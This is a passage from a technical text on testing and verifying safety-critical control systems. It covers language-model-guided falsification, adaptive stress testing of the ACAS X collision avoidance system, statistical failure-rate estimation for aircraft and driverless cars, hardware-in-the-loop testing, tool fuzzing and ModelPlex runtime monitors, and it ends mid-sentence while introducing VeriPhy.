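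The contest's speed limit of 120 shows the advantage of a language model over random sampling. Full throttle for the first three of the seven control points, and none afterwards, gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 s, a robustness of +0.4. Full throttle throughout reaches 120.2, which violates the limit by 0.2. Random sampling almost never sets all the relevant values that high, whereas a language model given the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" tries full throttle throughout as its first input.

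Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of 21 contest requirements and compared it with the best 2025 contest tool for each. It did better on 12 and tied on two. For six requirements, every run found a failure in the first simulation. The result on a requirement for the five cars may be more impressive, since the method needed 9 simulations on average and the best earlier tool needed 110. The method was limited to 100 simulations per run, while the other tools were allowed 1,500.

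It never broke four of the requirements and broke a fifth in one run out of ten. Two of the four concern gear changes, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failure to break these two to the flat scores. The shape of the inputs probably matters too. They used smooth throttle curves, with which random sampling broke one of the two requirements in one run out of ten and the other in three. Under the contest's other rules, which let the throttle jump, random sampling and GLLMPro broke both in every run.

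One experiment tested what the names contribute by removing the extra information from the prompt and using a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. With only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. With the formula and the names, it succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average. But on one requirement for the five cars, the bare prompt led to a violation in all ten runs and the full prompt in seven.

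The contest problems have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them, an advantage they would not have on an engineer's own system. Language models are also slow, with GPT-5 mini taking about 82 s per attempt on the gearbox model. That delay is worthwhile if a simulation takes hours, but not if it takes a fraction of a second. However, the larger model beat the two smaller ones on most requirements, so newer models would probably do better still.

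The method is strong partly because the language model never judges its own work. The falsifier takes the robustness from the simulation run, so a bad suggestion wastes one simulation but cannot produce a false failure. *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) shows what can happen without this separation. GPT-4.1 wrote test goals, plans and complete scenarios for packaged simulation models, and over six runs without human help, an average of 47% of the scenarios were valid. When an expert corrected its output along the way, nearly 100% were valid.

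### Looking for the most likely failure

A search for the lowest score tends to find extreme situations, such as another driver swerving into the car's lane too late for any controller to prevent a crash. Knowing that such a crash is possible doesn't help the designer much. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure, given a model of how probable each disturbance is.

Suppose the braking strength b in the weak-brakes example varies from trip to trip along a bell curve with an average of 7 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5. A search for the lowest robustness would find b = 4, where the car overshoots by 14 m. But that value is six standard deviations below the average. A value of 5.5 also causes a crash and is only three below, so values near 5.5 are about 730,000 times as likely as values near 4. Adaptive stress testing would therefore settle just below 5.56, where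 crashes begin.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game against the system under test. At each step of a simulated run, the searching program picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. It collects points as follows:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one.
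- If the run ends without a failure, it loses points in proportion to how far the run was from failing.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total ranks runs by how likely their whole sequence of disturbances is. If the bonus for failure is large enough, every failure scores higher than every safe run, and the most likely failure scores highest. The bonus is the same for a high-speed crash as for a light touch.

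Lee and colleagues search with Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play board games. It builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far and chooses branches by how well they have scored, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it completes the run with random disturbances and uses the final score to update every branch along the path it took.

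This approach requires a realistic model of everyone involved. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s while a pedestrian starts to cross. The search controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. If the pedestrian model makes sudden sprints too likely, the crash that the search identifies as most likely will involve a sprint that real pedestrians hardly ever make. Koren and colleagues also warn that the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar failures but not the most likely overall.

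If the search does find the most likely failure, no other single failure can be more probable. The total probability of failure can still be much higher, because less likely failures add up. A million different failures, each a thousandth as likely as the top one, are together a thousand times as likely as that one.

### Stress-testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to run 13 of ACAS X, the same collision avoidance prototype analysed in the safe-region proof. The FAA supplied it as compiled software that hides its internal state, so the search could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds produce the same encounter, so the search could return to any moment by replaying the encounter from the start.

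In the simulation, all aircraft carried ACAS X. Pilots followed every advisory exactly, after 5 s for a first advisory and 3 s for later ones. The search controlled the pilots' other actions, including turns and changes of speed, using probabilities from radar records of US air traffic. Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches with two aircraft, each from a different start, and 18 found a near mid-air collision. Of another 100 searches with three aircraft, 25 found one. These are not accident rates, because the starting positions already put the aircraft on course for a close encounter and the search was designed to bring them together.

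Random sampling with the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions. The searches found more as their computing time increased.

Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft failures by hand and found several patterns:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilot responded. In one encounter, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, and by the time the pilot did so the aircraft was below the other one.
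- One aircraft turned sharply, which left much less time before the two met.
- A pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the response delay and then obeyed it.
- Two aircraft were flying level at different heights, and one suddenly climbed or descended towards the other just before they passed.

Most failures combined several of these, and Lee and colleagues consider such failures very rare in practice. They also think their simulation makes the sudden manoeuvres too likely, because it leaves out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first advisory. ACAS X could react earlier to such cases, but it would then interrupt pilots more often in harmless ones.

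The three-aircraft searches exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair of ACAS X units exchanges messages that in effect settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. It then normally stays level while the others pass above and below. In the encounters the searches found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave them all the same target climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

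The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, but the search found it without being directed to it. In the simulator, one of these encounters was several billion times as likely as another three-aircraft failure, in which the middle aircraft was trapped between the other two. That relative likelihood made the problem worth fixing, and Lee and colleagues report that the teams for ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, were working on it.

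They also used the method to compare the two systems. Two simulations ran side by side with the same disturbances, and the search was rewarded when one system failed and the other did not. It returned 27,000 encounters from 2,700 starts. In 28 of them, a later version of ACAS X (run 15) allowed a near mid-air collision that TCAS avoided, and in 39, TCAS allowed one that ACAS X avoided. ACAS X sometimes failed where TCAS did not because it is designed to wait longer before alerting, so TCAS had warned the pilots sooner. The counts agree with estimates from ordinary simulation that ACAS X is safer overall, but the main use of these encounters is to show where the new system is worse than the old one.

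### What the proof could see and the search could not

The proof for run 13 covers only straight flight and a single intruder, so it could not have found the failures that involve turns or three aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues also left out intruders that carry their own collision avoidance system. Their comparison with the score table skipped the adjustments that ACAS X makes for coordination and the special advisory for encounters with several aircraft. The coordination flaw lies in the parts they left out. The later proofs by Cleaveland and colleagues allow the intruder to manoeuvre but still cover only two aircraft.

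The search ran the whole ACAS X program, but it tried only 2,000 simulated encounters from each two-aircraft starting condition, and every simulated pilot responded in the same way. The proof covers every way of complying with an advisory, which simulations could not do, however many were run.

Both methods exposed a weakness when an advisory interferes with aircraft that are about to cross in altitude. It appears in the proof's clearest counterexample and in the first pattern in the search. Both methods also assumed sensors without noise, so the results don't cover failures caused by sensor noise.

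### Why an empty search settles nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision. They do not count those starts as safe, because the search gives the same result whether there was no failure to find or it missed one. Falsification tools can only return "falsified" or "not falsified yet", unlike reachability tools, which can return "verified".

One of the contest's models is a steam condenser with a neural-network controller, and its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. In 2026, no tool found a violation of this requirement, even with up to 1,500 simulations in each of ten attempts. But FReaK, which did not enter that year, had found one in all ten of its attempts in the 2025 contest, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a simple approximation to the model, computes which states the approximation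 can reach, and uses the result to choose the next input. An engineer who had only the 2026 tools could easily have concluded that the controller met the requirement.

Some tools are designed to give useful information even when they find no failures. Part-X, an algorithm within Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of possible inputs that would break a requirement, with a 95% confidence range. One requirement is that the gearbox stays in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it. With smooth throttle curves, Part-X found no failure of this requirement and gave a range of zero to zero, but random sampling under the same contest rules found a failure in one attempt out of ten. When the throttle was allowed to jump, Part-X found a failure in every attempt, after about 13 simulations, and estimated that between 22% and 59% of the inputs would break the requirement.

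## Estimating failure rates from simulated runs

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen in use. To estimate the failure rate, engineers need a probability for every condition that varies from run to run. They can then draw conditions at random, run the simulation many times and count the failures. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation.

### Counting failures

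In the weak-brakes example, the car crashes if its brakes deliver less than 5.56 m/s², and braking strength follows a bell curve with an average of 7 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The exact crash rate, which is simple to calculate in this case, is 0.19%, or about one trip in 520.

If a system crashes in about 0.19% of simulated runs, 10,000 runs would produce 19 crashes on average, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 28. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100 failures, or 52,000 runs. Rarer failures need far more runs. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that estimating a one-in-a-billion chance of a near mid-air collision this way takes billions of simulated encounters.

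Often no simulated run fails, but the failure rate may still be above zero. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to about 5% when np reaches 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so after n runs without a failure we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Showing at this confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

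*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, uses this rule. One test simulated 50,000 encounters in which aircraft turn onto a near-collision course. With perfect sensors, ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large airliners, prevented every near mid-air collision, so the rule gives a rate below 6 in 100,000. With realistic sensor errors, the rate was about 5 in 100,000.

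The rule applies only to independent random draws. It doesn't cover falsification, where each input depends on earlier scores, or scenarios that an engineer picked by hand. Near-copies don't count as separate runs either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect the car's driving.

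### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for it. If p(x) is the real probability of conditions x and q(x) is their probability in the test, the estimate from n runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × fail(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w makes a failure count for less if the test made its conditions more common.

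For the car, the engineer could draw the braking strength from a bell curve centred on 5.5 m/s² instead of 7. More than half of the runs then crash. A crash at 5.5 m/s² gets a weight of 0.011, and one at 5 m/s² gets a weight of 0.0006. The weighted average is 0.19%, as before, but 1,000 runs now estimate it with a relative error of about 6%. Plain sampling would need about 160,000 runs for the same accuracy.

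A badly chosen q can hide failures. Suppose the car also crashes if the brakes exceed 8.5 m/s², because the wheels lock and it skids. This would happen on about 0.13% of trips and raise the true crash rate to 0.33%. But the shifted curve produces such a value only about once in a billion runs, so the estimate would stay at 0.19% and still look precise. Katz and colleagues also describe choosing q as difficult. They mention the cross-entropy method as one remedy, which adjusts q over several rounds of simulation.

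Another technique, subset simulation, splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. A one-in-a-million crash might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted industry practitioners, some companies already use subset simulation for automated driving but find it hard to apply when scenarios have many variables.

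These methods work on commercial software as well as textbook examples. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of them, including the adaptive stress testing described earlier, to a driverless truck system and found rare failures where plain random sampling found none.

Road tests have no real equivalent, because nobody knows exactly how probable each situation is on a given route. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) found no work that tried to calculate how many ordinary test miles a deliberately difficult route could replace.

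### Building simulated air traffic

A collision avoidance system's estimated failure rate depends on the encounters simulated. These come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they are close to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008) is the original report on the model used in much of the ACAS X work. The model covers aircraft with transponders, which report their altitude to radar.

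Katz and colleagues describe how researchers build such a model. They search radar tracks, in this case nine months of data from much of the continental United States, for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other. From each pair they extract variables such as altitude, speed, turn rate and climb rate. They then fit two Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on others. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. One network generates the starting situation, and the other generates the changes from one moment to the next. Air traffic controllers influence both aircraft in an encounter, so the model generates the two paths together. For aircraft flying by sight without a controller, researchers can generate the paths separately.

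Radar tracks also contain pilots' reactions to the collision avoidance system already in use. For its European version of the model, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, removed the effect of recorded advisories from the tracks. Otherwise the simulated aircraft would be avoiding each other before the system under test acted.

### ACAS X compared with TCAS

Lee and colleagues reproduce figures from the FAA that compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, on three sets of simulated encounters.

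| Encounter set | Encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, TCAS | Same, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 | 19.6% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 | 16.8% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 54.4% |

LLCEM is the radar-based model from Lincoln Laboratory. (Its two printed rates actually give a reduction of 20.0%.)

The smallest set, SA01, shows the largest reduction because its encounters are different, not because of sampling error. If every encounter counts equally, SA01 produced about 4,100 near mid-air collisions with TCAS and 1,900 with ACAS Xa, enough to estimate the reduction to within a few percentage points. With TCAS, about one SA01 encounter in 24 ends in a near mid-air collision, which is 188 times the LLCEM rate. Each percentage is valid only for its own mix of encounters, so running more SA01 encounters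 would not bring its result closer to 17%.

European traffic gives a similar result to the two larger sets. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used a model built from over 12 million flight hours of radar data to simulate close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Compared with TCAS, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 16% to 24% if both pilots followed their advisories and by about 47% if one did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, however, TCAS was more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

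### The simulated pilot

The standard pilot model in these studies comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization. As in the stress tests, the simulated pilot obeys every advisory, responding to the first after 5 s and to any later one after 2.5 s.

Real pilots comply far less often. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites radar data from around 20 large US airports showing that pilots followed 62% of initial advisories to climb or descend. A European analysis found that, 8 s after such advisories, pilots had either not responded or done the opposite in 27% of cases.

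Validation studies usually allow for this by mixing two simulated results:

P(R) = R × P(both pilots respond) + (1 − R) × P(one pilot ignores every advisory)

P is the probability of a near mid-air collision and R is the assumed response rate. The formula leaves out encounters in which both pilots ignore their advisories. If each pilot independently ignored 38% of advisories, both would do so in 14% of encounters.

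The Dutch study instead drew pilots' responses and sensor errors at random in each run. Its risk estimates were often higher than the conventional ones, and the difference was consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. In encounters where aircraft change their climb or descent, sensor errors raised the risk by about 70% for TCAS and 120% for ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa was still 11% safer, but these figures imply an advantage of roughly 30% without sensor errors. Whether pilots responded affected the risk much more than which system was used. The study used artificial encounters and a development version of ACAS Xa, so its percentages don't apply to any real airspace, but they show that an estimated advantage can depend heavily on assumptions that many studies keep fixed.

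### Estimating crash rates for driverless cars

A simulation of road traffic needs drivers who make mistakes, or a driverless car will have almost nothing to avoid. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, begin with a model of ordinary driving fitted to recorded traffic. They then give each simulated driver a small chance, at every time step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust the probability of each kind of mistake and rerun the simulation until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

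Importance sampling can save simulation time. In one method, the program finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test at each critical moment and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable, while all the other vehicles behave normally. Each run is then weighted by the product of the corrections for these changed probabilities at every step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, apply the method to the open-source driving software Autoware on a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. In about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash 3.00 times per million miles, about a thousandth of that rate.

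Before the test, Liu and colleagues checked the simulated human drivers against five years of Michigan crash data. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. Liu and colleagues had tuned the drivers' mistakes to crash statistics, so a close match was largely to be expected, though they take it as confirmation that the traffic is realistic. The check also covers only the human drivers, not how people would behave around a driverless car, and there is no comparison with Autoware's crash rate on real roads.

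Liu and colleagues also bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the rest of the system the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out every crash caused by failing to see something. They drove a real car with Autoware on the physical track, where it also crashed, but the other cars were virtual and they again bypassed the perception software.

None of this is likely to change the conclusion about Autoware, because the simulation would have to overstate its crash rate a thousandfold for that conclusion to be wrong. The runs also exposed specific faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a merging car and then got stuck, a problem its developers fixed. It also kept driving when it had the right of way, even if another car was clearly not going to stop.

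The doubts would matter much more for a car that drives about as well as people do. Under the 3/n rule, it would take a million crash-free simulated miles to show that the car crashes less than 3.00 times per million miles, which is easy. But if crashes were only half as likely in simulated traffic as in real traffic, a car that crashed more often than human drivers could still pass.

Another way to get realistic crashes is to start from records of real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses such records to guide simulated crashes through four stages, from a driver's intention to the collision. This produces realistic test cases but no crash rate, because the rate also depends on how often the situations before a crash arise. Public benchmarks can also leave out how often situations arise. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises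 the CARLA Leaderboard, a ranking of driving software in simulation, for adding up failures without accounting for how often its test cases occur on real roads.

### Why more runs don't correct a wrong model

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 100 times as many runs make it ten times smaller, but more runs don't reduce an error in the model. Suppose the car's real brakes slow it at an average of 6.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 7. The true crash rate is then 2.9%, but a million runs with the assumed average would give 0.19%, with a standard error of 0.004 percentage points. That estimate is too low by a factor of 15.

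Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found an error of this kind in a common model of human drivers. The model predicts a driver's average acceleration and adds random variation from a bell curve. It fits everyday driving well but gives extreme actions almost no probability. In recorded driving, deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as frequent as the bell curve predicts.

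Traffic simulators based on such models therefore often fail to produce realistic crash rates, and more runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that obtained reasonable rates only after correcting the simulator's predictions by several orders of magnitude.

Chen and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a formula that gives extreme actions a higher probability. They fitted it to ordinary driving data, and the simulated crash rates then agreed with real statistics without further correction. This is a stronger check than the one in the Michigan study, because the crash statistics were not used in the fitting.

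Statistical confidence comes from the assumption that each run is a new chance to observe a failure. A modelling error shared by every run removes that chance for any failure the error hides. If all the simulated pilots respond after exactly 5 s, 75 million encounters provide no information about what happens when a pilot takes 10 s. Likewise, a million laps simulated with perfect perception can't reveal a failure caused by the cameras missing a pedestrian.

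Comparing two systems in the same simulation cancels some errors. If the simulated traffic contains twice as many dangerous encounters as the real airspace, the risk doubles for both ACAS X and TCAS, and the percentage reduction in risk stays the same. But sensor errors and pilot behaviour didn't affect the two systems equally in the Dutch study, so errors in modelling them don't cancel. Developers also tuned ACAS X repeatedly using simulated encounters and an assumed pilot model, so a test that shares those assumptions may overstate its safety. EUROCONTROL's separate radar data reduce this concern, although its encounter model is adapted from the American one.

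The encounters also become outdated. EUROCONTROL took them from traffic in 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, and did not try to model future operations. Even after simulating the equivalent of 30 billion flight hours, it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service to catch risks missing from the simulated encounters.

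## Checking the software and hardware that will be deployed

Most of the evidence so far concerns a model of the controller, or software running on an ordinary computer, but a car or aircraft will run compiled code on its own processor, connected to real sensors and actuators. To find errors introduced between the model and the deployed system, engineers repeat the closed-loop tests in stages, each time replacing another part of the controller with the real one while still simulating the plant.

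| Stage | What is real | Errors it can first reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; the controller is a diagram or a set of formulas | A wrong control rule |
| Software in the loop | The controller's code, compiled for a desktop computer | Rounding, overflow, mistakes in turning the model into code |
| Processor in the loop | The code compiled for the target processor and running on it | Missed deadlines, lack of memory, faults in the target's compiler |
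| Hardware in the loop | The whole control computer, with its connectors and networks | Crossed wires, wrongly scaled signals, late or reordered messages |

Some lost flights, including the first Ariane 5 launch, followed integration tests that engineers had left incomplete.

### Four faults in the braking car

The braking rule requires a gap of at least [v² + (A + b)(Ae² + 2ev)] / (2b). Suppose the code computes this gap in millimetres with 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. At 20 m/s the part in square brackets comes to 432,160,000, and the rule works. At 46 m/s (166 km/h) it comes to 2,189,760,000, which is too large, and on most processors the result wraps round to a negative number. The code then computes a required gap of −175 m instead of 182 m and lets the car accelerate however close the obstacle is. The model doesn't have this fault because its numbers have no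 upper limit. Software-in-the-loop tests can reveal it, but only if they include that speed.

Rounding can invalidate a proof too. A clock that adds 0.1 s in every control cycle always moves forward in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point it stops after about three weeks. Once it reads 2,097,152 s, the next number it can represent is 0.25 s later, so adding 0.1 s rounds back to the old value. If the controller uses this clock to reject sensor readings older than 0.3 s, it will accept every reading taken after the clock stops, however old, because the computed age stays at zero.

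Testing for timing faults requires running the software on the target processor. A desktop computer may finish a control cycle in a millisecond, while the car's processor takes 0.15 s instead of the 0.1 s assumed in the proof. A car that accelerates exactly 36.0 m from the obstacle, the shortest distance at which the controller allows it, would then hit the obstacle at 4.0 m/s.

The last fault concerns the order of messages. Suppose the car's network carries speed and distance in separate messages, and the distance arrives one cycle late. The controller then combines the current speed of 20 m/s with a distance that is 2 m out of date. If the old distance was just at the limit, the car accelerates and hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s, even though every line of code is correct.

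Engineers can look for some timing faults before the hardware exists. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an industrial robot whose controller must finish each cycle within a fixed period and exchange messages within a set delay. Engineers first run the controller on a model of the scheduler, the communication network and the arm, and later on the physical platform. The simulation can show that the design meets its deadlines, but only if the modelled delays are accurate.

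### A plant that keeps up with real time

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the simulated plant has to respond as fast as the real one. A co-simulation can pause while a solver takes smaller steps, but a physical control computer keeps reading its inputs. *A synchronous rendering of hybrid systems for designing Plant-on-a-Chip (PoC)* (Malik, Roop and colleagues, 2015) presents Piha, a tool that removes the need for a solver during the test. Piha solves the plant's differential equations symbolically in advance and generates C code that only evaluates the solutions. The code can run on a chip that replaces the plant, which is useful for testing pacemakers because tests on a real heart may require animals. The generated code was faster and smaller than Simulink's. Piha accepts only models that meet certain conditions, and it cannot handle equations without an exact solution.

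The name of this stage isn't uniform. Malik and colleagues use "hardware-in-the-loop" for a controller connected to the real plant.

### Faults in the tools

Engineers often draw a controller as a Simulink diagram and use a code generator to translate it into C. A fault in Simulink or the code generator can introduce an error even when the design is correct. Researchers look for such faults by fuzzing, which here means feeding the tools large numbers of automatically generated diagrams.

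Two fuzzing tools for Simulink, SLforge and SLEMI, found eight and nine bugs respectively. *SLGPT* (2021) used a language model to generate test diagrams. Of nearly 3,000 diagrams, 13 crashed Simulink. MathWorks, which makes Simulink, confirmed the two underlying bugs but already knew about them. After training on public diagrams, the language model produced 14 more that crashed Simulink. MathWorks did not count the main crash in this group as a bug, because Simulink's editor cannot create such a file.

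Silent errors are more dangerous than crashes because crashes get noticed, and the tools that check software can have silent errors too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Researchers have also fuzzed Dafny, a language whose compiler proves programs correct before translating them. If the translation is wrong, the proof holds for the source code but not for the program that runs, and neither the proof nor a review of the source will reveal the error. One safeguard is to check mathematically that the generated code matches the diagram it came from. For linear controllers, this check has exposed a known bug in a widely used code generator and a previously unknown one in a tool that rewrites code.

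Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, tested Simulink Design Verifier, which MathWorks sells for proving properties of Simulink diagrams. This is difficult partly because Simulink's arithmetic has surprising corner cases. With 8-bit integers, 127 × 2 gives either −2 or 127, depending on a setting. Dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying by 12 gives 4, because Simulink doesn't round the intermediate result, while the same two steps written in C with integers give 0.

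The tests covered ten basic block types in 2,168 small diagrams. In the first round every input had a fixed value, and the 2025 version of Design Verifier agreed with the simulator in 96% of cases. Nearly all the failures occurred because the tool rejected infinite values, which is harmless because the user sees the rejection. In the second round some inputs could vary over a range, and Ishii and colleagues compared the results with those of a second checker. The two agreed in 90% of cases. In 101 of the others, Design Verifier reported that a property was valid although a run that reached infinity violated it. The 2020 version had a lower pass rate but made this error in only 57 cases, partly because it reached no verdict on many of the rest.

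These rates are a poor guide to ordinary diagrams, because the test inputs deliberately included the largest numbers a computer can represent. But infinite values do occur in control software. For example, a controller that divides the gap to the car ahead by the closing speed gets infinity whenever both cars are moving at the same speed. The second checker's perfect score in the first round isn't independent evidence, because the researchers corrected the checker until it passed, and one of them works for the company that sells it.

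### Checking a transport aircraft at several levels

*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) shows how much a proof about a realistic Simulink model can cover. The model is NASA's Transport Class Model, which simulates a twin-engine airliner in about 5,700 blocks. It came without written requirements, so the team derived 20 properties of the autopilot from federal aviation regulations and Boeing 737 training manuals.

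One property says that the autopilot can make the aircraft climb at a set rate. For a property like this, the team combined smaller facts about separate components:

- The mode logic switches on the climb controller when the pilot selects it and leaves the control stick alone.
- The mode logic keeps the altitude controller off unless the pilot has selected altitude mode.
- The altitude controller sends no command while it is off.
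- The climb controller moves its pitch command in the direction that corrects the climb rate.

Together these facts imply that only the climb controller is in charge and that it steers the right way. The team first tried to prove each property in one piece. Some proofs took about two seconds. Other properties were still unproved after five hours, and the team proved them only after splitting them into facts about components.

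The first attempts exposed errors in the model. The altitude controller produced commands while it was off, and the pilot's manual inputs did not override the autopilot on all three axes. Both occurred because the model was incomplete, so they are not evidence of faults in a real airliner. After corrections, the team proved every property except those about functions missing from the model, such as the spoilers.

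The work took about three person-months, including 0.2 for running the proofs. Most of the rest went into finding the properties, stating them precisely and writing down assumptions about the aircraft. These assumptions limit the result. For example, the climb property covers only the direction of the command, and the team assumed that the aircraft would respond by climbing. The proofs apply to a translation of the diagram, not to compiled code, and the translation matches the diagram only up to rounding and the choice of time step.

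### Monitors derived from a proof

A proof about a model no longer applies once the real system departs from the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a monitor from a model proved safe in differential dynamic logic. The monitor is a small program that runs beside the controller, checks whether the system still matches the model, and triggers a safe fallback action when it doesn't.

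It is easy to choose the wrong thing to monitor. If the monitor in the braking car watches the safety property, it reports a crash when the gap reaches zero. Watching the invariant, v² ≤ 2b × gap, is also too late, because by the time a car violates it, full braking can't prevent the crash. ModelPlex instead asks whether the model could have moved from the previous state to the present one. In the logic this reads

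⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (x = x⁺)

where x stands for the state as the program runs, x⁺ for the state now observed, and the angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run". The formula contains differential equations, which a car can't solve afresh in every cycle. KeYmaera X therefore applies its proof rules in advance until only arithmetic is left. For the braking car, the arithmetic would be:

- The command was −6 m/s², or it was 2 m/s² and the gap was at least the limit.
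- The speed changed by the command times the elapsed time, and the gap shrank by the matching distance.
- No more than 0.1 s passed, and the speed was never negative.

ModelPlex uses several monitors. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces a forbidden one with the fallback, which for the car is full braking. The model monitor compares successive sensor readings to detect physical behavior that the model doesn't allow, but only after it has happened. The prediction monitor allows for the plant deviating from the model by up to a stated amount, and triggers the fallback if any such deviation could break the invariant before the next decision. For example, if the car's real acceleration may exceed the command by up to 0.5 m/s², the minimum gap at which this monitor permits acceleration at 20 m/s rises from 36.0 m to 36.2 m.

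Mitsch and Platzer tested two of the monitors on a simulated water tank that must not overflow. Every 2 s the controller sets the inflow, which may be at most the free space divided by 2 s. After 4 s the controller set an inflow above this limit, and the controller monitor drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 s, water entered slightly faster than the controller had set. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the inflow the controller had set was within the limit. The model monitor detected it at the next reading, and the disturbance was small enough for draining to keep the tank from overflowing.

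A fallback generally works only if the deviation is bounded and leaves the fallback effective. If the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6, one period of braking from 20 m/s slows the car to 19.5 m/s instead of 19.4. The monitor could detect that with an accurate speed sensor, but the only fallback is to use the same weak brakes. The monitor is more useful if it detects the weakness during an earlier, harmless stop.

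KeYmaera X derived controller monitors for four models, including a cruise control and a robot, in 0.3 to 23 s each. The monitors take little computation to run, as each contains between 12 and 163 arithmetic and logical operations. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares them with Simplex, an older design in which a trusted controller takes over from an experimental one. ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct and also checks the plant.

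ModelPlex still relies on accurate sensor readings, although *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. ModelPlex also doesn't verify that the monitor program matches its formula over real numbers, so overflow or a faulty compiler could break the monitor just as easily as the controller.

### From the proof to machine code

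Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, close most of that gap. Their main example is a small robot that drives towards obstacles at a speed of up to V. It may keep driving only if the distance ahead is at least εV, where ε is the longest time between two decisions. At 25 cm/s and 0.22 s, that is 5.5 cm. VeriPhy starts from a safety proof for this model and proceeds as follows:

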